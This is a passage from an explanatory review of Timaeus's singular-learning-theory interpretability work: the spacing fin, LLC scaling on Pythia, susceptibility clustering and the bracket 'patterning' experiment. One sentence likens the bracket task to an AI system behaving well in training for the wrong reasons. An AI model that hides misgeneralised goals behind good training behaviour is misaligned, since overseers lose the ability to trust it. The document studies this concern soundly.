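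- **Step 9,000**, the end of LM3: a cluster of spacing tokens (spaces, newlines and tabs) has separated from the body, which otherwise still looks scrambled.
- **Step 17,500**, the end of LM4: the body has thickened, with repeated sequences along the belly and word endings along the back. The spacing cluster has rejoined it at the tail end.
- **Step 49,900**, the end of training: the spacing tokens form a fin, now attached on both sides.

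The thickening corresponds to the formation of the induction circuit. Among tokens that continue a repeated sequence, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. This increase matches the known timing of the circuit's formation but adds no new information about it. Wang and Murfet later found no similar increase in models they had prevented from learning induction, which supports this interpretation of the thickening.

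### The spacing fin

The fin, which was new, consists mostly of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, as in indented code. The number of preceding spacing tokens tends to increase towards the fin's outer edge, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces. Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a structure, possibly spread over many heads, that distinguishes spacing tokens and counts them. Such a structure would be hard to find by looking for a small circuit. The fin is also not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in the middle of a dense cluster.

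The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how such a structure would work. The evidence for counting is that average susceptibilities change steadily as the number of preceding spaces rises. Counting would produce this pattern, but there may be a simpler explanation. Another space becomes easier to predict as a run of spaces gets longer, and the heads' susceptibilities could reflect that without the model keeping any count. Ruling this out would take an experiment on the mechanism, like those earlier researchers ran on induction heads.

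Wang and Murfet showed that the fin depends on the training data. They trained one model on text with each run of spaces reduced to a single space, and the tokens that had formed the fin spread out towards the tail. They trained another on text with about half of the closing curly brackets replaced by runs of up to 50, and it developed a new fin, with brackets ordered by how many came before them. They designed both changes by hand after looking at the original picture, rather than calculating them from susceptibilities. The experiments make it unlikely that the fin is an accident of one picture, but they don't explain its mechanism. They also suggest that a fin may appear for any token that often comes in long runs.

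The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, probably also contributes. The 3M model uses a cut-down version of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The smaller vocabulary lacks many words, so the spaces before them often become separate tokens. In some of the datasets, spacing tokens are the most common type. Wang, Baker and colleagues expect that a different tokenizer could lead a model to learn different structures.

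### Whether the pictures can be trusted

UMAP is known to distort data, because no drawing in two or three dimensions can preserve all the distances between points in 16 dimensions. UMAP gives priority to local distances, so the distance between two far-apart groups may mean little. It also tends to draw points at a roughly even density, even when the density of the data varies. These distortions are a particular problem for a paper that describes the overall shape of a body and how its parts join.

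Wang, Baker and colleagues reply that their conclusions depend on which tokens are near each other, both in the drawing and in the original data. They varied the number of neighbours UMAP considers for each point from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. They also supported their main observations with numbers calculated without UMAP, including the second component's rising share of the variance and the average susceptibilities for each type of token.

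This is a good answer for the thickening and the ordering of spaces, since both can be seen in the original 16 numbers. It is less convincing for finer details of the serpent's shape, such as when and where the fin rejoins the body. The researchers advise caution about the serpent's geometry. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Pythia models, calls UMAP's role "purely illustrative" and finds clusters by running an algorithm directly on the susceptibilities. It also removes the uniform first component, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens.

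The pictures from all four training runs look broadly alike, and each has a spacing fin. Wang, Baker and colleagues consider this a sign of a universal "body plan", set to some degree by the architecture and the data. However, the spacing tokens broke away from the body and later rejoined it in only two of the runs, and the researchers do not know why. All four runs used the same architecture, training data and tokenizer, so the results do not show whether a different kind of language model would develop in the same way.

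Wang, Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the size of the model, and that it is an open question whether such pictures can help discover structure in larger ones. Baker and colleagues had similarly not expected PCA alone to be enough in larger models, which learn more complex patterns. They described their results as a validation that simple analysis finds simple patterns in simple models.

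## What happened on larger models, and how critics judge it

In early 2025, Timaeus announced that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, roughly a thousand times the size of the 3M model. A few hundred samples over a handful of sampling runs (chains) often gave consistent measurements, although its researchers had worried that larger models would need far more. They also used the adaptive step sizes of the optimiser RMSProp, which made the results less sensitive to the sampler's settings. Sampling takes more memory than training, but their rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior.

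### LLC estimates up to 6.9 billion parameters

In October 2025, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues published detailed evidence in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They estimated the LLC of Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using four chains of 100 or 200 steps. Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so they compared their estimates with compressibility, which ought to rise and fall with it. Compressibility here means how coarsely one can store a model's weights before its predictions suffer.

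Storing a weight in fewer bits means rounding it to a coarser grid. If the region of low loss around the trained network is large, even a coarse grid will have a point inside it. An informal argument from the volume definition of the LLC gives:

bits needed per parameter ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

Here d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. For a given model and tolerance, doubling the LLC should double the number of bits.

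To test this, the researchers rounded the weights of each checkpoint to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values. They recorded the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Within each model, this number increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect linear fit).

This result is weaker than it looks. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the straight line was fitted to the number of values or to its logarithm, the number of bits. More importantly, the LLC and the number of values both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives a similar curve. The high R² therefore does not show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the step count. A harder test would compare models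 with different LLCs that had trained for the same number of steps.

Other ways of compressing the models gave less clear results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the curve for Pythia-6.9B flattened late in training. Removing attention heads gave such irregular results that the researchers did not compare them with the LLC.

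The absolute values are also implausible, since the estimates are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. An LLC of 300 would mean that halving the permitted loss takes only 300 extra bits of precision across the whole network. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the "serious problems" with current practice, and compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings. Their results support the idea that the LLC tracks something real as a large model trains. But they don't resolve Skalse's doubt, which was about whether a low LLC implies a simple function, not whether it allows the weights to be stored coarsely.

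### Why looking at components costs more

One LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a high-end GPU. But this gives one number for the entire network, and most of the structure that interests researchers is local. Susceptibilities are local but take much more compute. The sampler moves only one head's weights at a time, so its samples can't be used for any other head, and researchers have to run it again for each component.

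Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of analysing one checkpoint as:

cost ≈ m × C × (T + kF)

Measuring one component takes about 100 samples, and each sample requires one training step and one forward pass on each dataset. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 384 attention heads, so measuring every head in either model takes about 38,400 training steps and the same number of forward passes on each dataset. This cost around $2,000 for the smaller model and $5,000 for the larger one.

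Those figures are for a single checkpoint. A developmental study needs many, and Baker and colleagues expect the total to be comparable to the cost of training the model. They see no fundamental obstacle to reaching 10 billion parameters, and preliminary work suggested that measuring only some of the heads might be enough. They also point out that ablation, too, requires a separate run for each component. Still, a method that costs about as much as training is hard to use routinely on the largest models, which are already extremely expensive to train.

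### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports the most detailed results beyond the 3M model, from a study of Pythia-14M. In spectroscopy, chemists infer a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. Similarly, the researchers make a token slightly more frequent and record how the model's components respond. Their theory treats the data as a mixture of patterns, such as "a capital letter follows a full stop", and a token's susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the model's responses to each pattern. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities, and tokens that share a strong pattern should form a cluster if the model has learned that pattern.

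The researchers took 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, and computed 32 susceptibilities for each token. They linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. They then looked for groups of tokens with low conductance, which is the share of a group's total link strength that leads outside it. A random group has a conductance of about 1.

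The algorithm finds such groups by starting a random walk at one token and repeatedly returning to it. It ranks the other tokens by how often the walk reaches them, then cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It sets aside the group above the cut and starts again from another token. Many walks begin in a large, dense mass of tokens with no clear boundary, which the algorithm discards.

This produced 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, and the same is true of opening brackets in f(x) and in list labels such as (a). Other clusters group different tokens, such as the variable names h, u and y after a multiplication sign. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also examined 30 random clusters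 in detail and judged that, in most, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

These are far more patterns than anyone had found by using susceptibilities on the 3M model. Most are low-level, though, and concern punctuation, grammar, code and mathematical notation. A cluster also shows only that the model responds similarly to certain tokens, not how it computes its predictions for them.

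### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against another method, sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity by combining a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. No ready-made autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used ones for Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers.

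They looked at up to 30 examples from each cluster and counted a feature as a match if, in at least 80% of them, it was unusually active on the cluster's token relative to the surrounding text. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Nearly all the matching features were active in fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters.

This is reasonable evidence that the clusters are not noise, but the exact rate means little. Many clusters consist of a single common token, such as "will", and an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features may well have one for that word regardless of how researchers group their examples. Gordon and colleagues don't report a match rate for a simpler grouping, such as sorting by token, which would show how much of the agreement comes from these single-token matches. They also caution against reading too much into the figure. Their method puts each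 token in at most one cluster, whereas several autoencoder features are usually active at once, so an unmatched cluster is not necessarily something the autoencoders missed.

### What the 1.4-billion-parameter check shows

Gordon and colleagues then tested whether the same clusters exist in five larger Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the clusters found in Pythia-14M and recalculated their conductance using each larger model's susceptibilities. If the clusters were specific to the small model, their tokens should no longer have grouped together and their conductance should have been close to 1, but it was significantly lower in every model.

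Tokens that get similar responses in the small model also tend to get similar responses in larger ones. The researchers chose the groups in advance, so this result is a check on the small model's clusters, not a discovery about the larger models. Random groups are also an easy comparison to beat, since the tokens in a group of only commas would probably get similar responses in any language model.

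When they ran the search directly on the larger models, they found fewer clusters:

| Model | Clusters | Susceptibilities per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Almost all of these clusters were interpretable, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Larger models make better predictions and have presumably learned more patterns, so the falling cluster count suggests that the method is losing resolution. Gordon and colleagues offer several possible reasons: sampling may be harder with more parameters, distances become noisier when each token has 410 values instead of 32, and the boundaries between clusters may blur when a model responds to more patterns. They suggest that dictionary learning, the idea behind sparse autoencoders,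 might recover more patterns.

### Do the sampler's settings drive the results?

The researchers' own papers contain some of the most specific criticism of the sampler. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that LLC estimates change with the inverse temperature β, although in theory β should not matter much because the LLC formula multiplies by nβ to cancel its effect. The only value with a theoretical justification, 1/log n, makes estimates unstable in their experiments. They therefore have to assume that the resulting error does not distort comparisons between checkpoints of the same model.

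The settings also vary between studies. Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30 for the 3M model, while Gordon and colleagues set it to 3 for the smaller Pythia models and 10 for the two largest. This makes it harder to tell whether differences between models come from the models or from the measurement. Standard settings can also push the weights of Pythia-1B far from their trained values, which adds to the concern.

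Gordon and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the analysis of Pythia-14M with samples that ignored the loss, made by adding random noise of the same typical size to every weight. If the results had been the same, the local posterior would have been irrelevant, but the noise gave 288 clusters, which were smaller on average (567 tokens instead of 976) and contained a less varied mix of tokens. The clusters also no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The model's components responded more alike, with the first principal component explaining 87% of the variance instead of 71%.

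This is some of the best evidence that the loss landscape provides information a generic perturbation test would miss. But random noise still found more than half as many clusters, and the researchers tried only the noise level implied by their usual settings. The comparison also cannot show that the samples accurately represent the local posterior, because a sampler could use the loss well and still badly misestimate the quantities in Watanabe's theory.

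### Does it find anything that other tools miss?

Clusters are more believable when they closely match features already found by sparse autoencoders, but they also add less to what is known. Gordon and colleagues found a network of linked clusters that follows the parts of an HTML tag, from the opening bracket to the closing one, and acknowledge that earlier researchers had described a very similar network of autoencoder features. The induction circuit was also already known. The clearest candidates for new findings are the multigram circuit and the spacing fin, both in the 3M model.

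Wang and colleagues, who found the fin, expect susceptibilities and circuit analysis to complement each other. Researchers could use susceptibilities to locate an interesting structure, then work out its mechanism by other means. This approach is sensible, but it would be more convincing if someone had carried out both steps for a structure first found in a larger model.

Researchers can also study development without singular learning theory. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, lists Timaeus's papers alongside *Crosscoding Through Time*, in which Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut track how linguistic features emerge and consolidate during a language model's training. Crosscoders are related to sparse autoencoders and don't require a local posterior, so such work competes directly with the original promise of developmental interpretability.

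### Using the measurements to control training

Supporters can reply that susceptibilities, unlike most interpretability tools, connect a model's internal structure to its training data. A table of susceptibilities shows approximately how much each internal quantity changes when the data changes slightly. In *Patterning* (January 2026), Wang and Murfet invert this table to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired internal change. Their experiment on the induction circuit used this idea, but a second experiment, on small transformers that classify strings of brackets, is closer to a real alignment problem.

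The transformers had to decide whether a string such as (()()) is correctly nested. Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as ))((. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the training data either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The two rules give different answers only on the omitted strings, so a model has to be tested on those to find out which rule it has learned. This resembles the worry that an AI system could behave well throughout training for the wrong reasons.

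When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They found two recognisable types, generated more of each, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
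| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra strings chosen to favour counting | 0.004 |
| With extra strings chosen to favour nesting | 0.497 |

High accuracy means that a model has learned nesting. The strings chosen to favour counting worked as predicted. They raised the LLC of the nesting solution, hardly affected that of the counting solution, and led all 100 models to count. The other strings moved the models towards nesting, as intended, but not in the way predicted. They should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an approximation that assumes very small changes.

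The researchers shifted how models generalise using only strings on which both rules agree, which is impressive. But they knew both solutions beforehand and had trained models that had learned each one, which they could measure. Developers of a large language model would have neither a list of the ways it might generalise nor a separate copy of the model for each. The answer-scoring models in the follow-up, *Patterning in Practice*, are closer to the tools developers use for alignment.

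### Outcomes, safety and Resolution

Timaeus made progress towards its 2025 targets but fell short of the tens of billions of parameters it had aimed for. Urdshals and colleagues reached 6.9 billion with the LLC. Gordon and colleagues reached 1.4 billion with susceptibilities and noted that nobody had yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis "at frontier scale". The compression paper, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, appeared in October instead of April as planned. It offers a possible way to calculate a limit on how far a thief could compress a stolen model, but does not do the calculation and leaves the security analysis to future work.

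The experiments described here measure openly released models or steer very small ones. None has made frontier models demonstrably safer, which was the most ambitious target. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called for researchers to judge interpretability by its usefulness on practical tasks. The team was proposing a general standard, not judging Timaeus's work, but within that work, the compression and bracket experiments come closest to meeting it. They only partly provide the stronger evidence that Gleave asked for in 2024, because neither shows that the theory solves a problem that developers of large models currently have.

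Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus researchers helped to found, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. In the launch post, its founders cite Timaeus's work as a rare case of pure theory leading to "practical applications at billion-parameter scale". The LLC estimates and the cluster check are better described as measurements at that scale than as applications. The founders also write, more cautiously, that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory, which would include Timaeus, has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier.

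They also write that singular learning theory is not enough on its own. Developers might use it to decide when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not to decide what that behaviour should be. To address that question, Resolution plans to combine the theory with other approaches, including scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The organisation later received a $160 million grant, which gives the researchers far more resources to test their methods on large models but is not evidence that the methods work.
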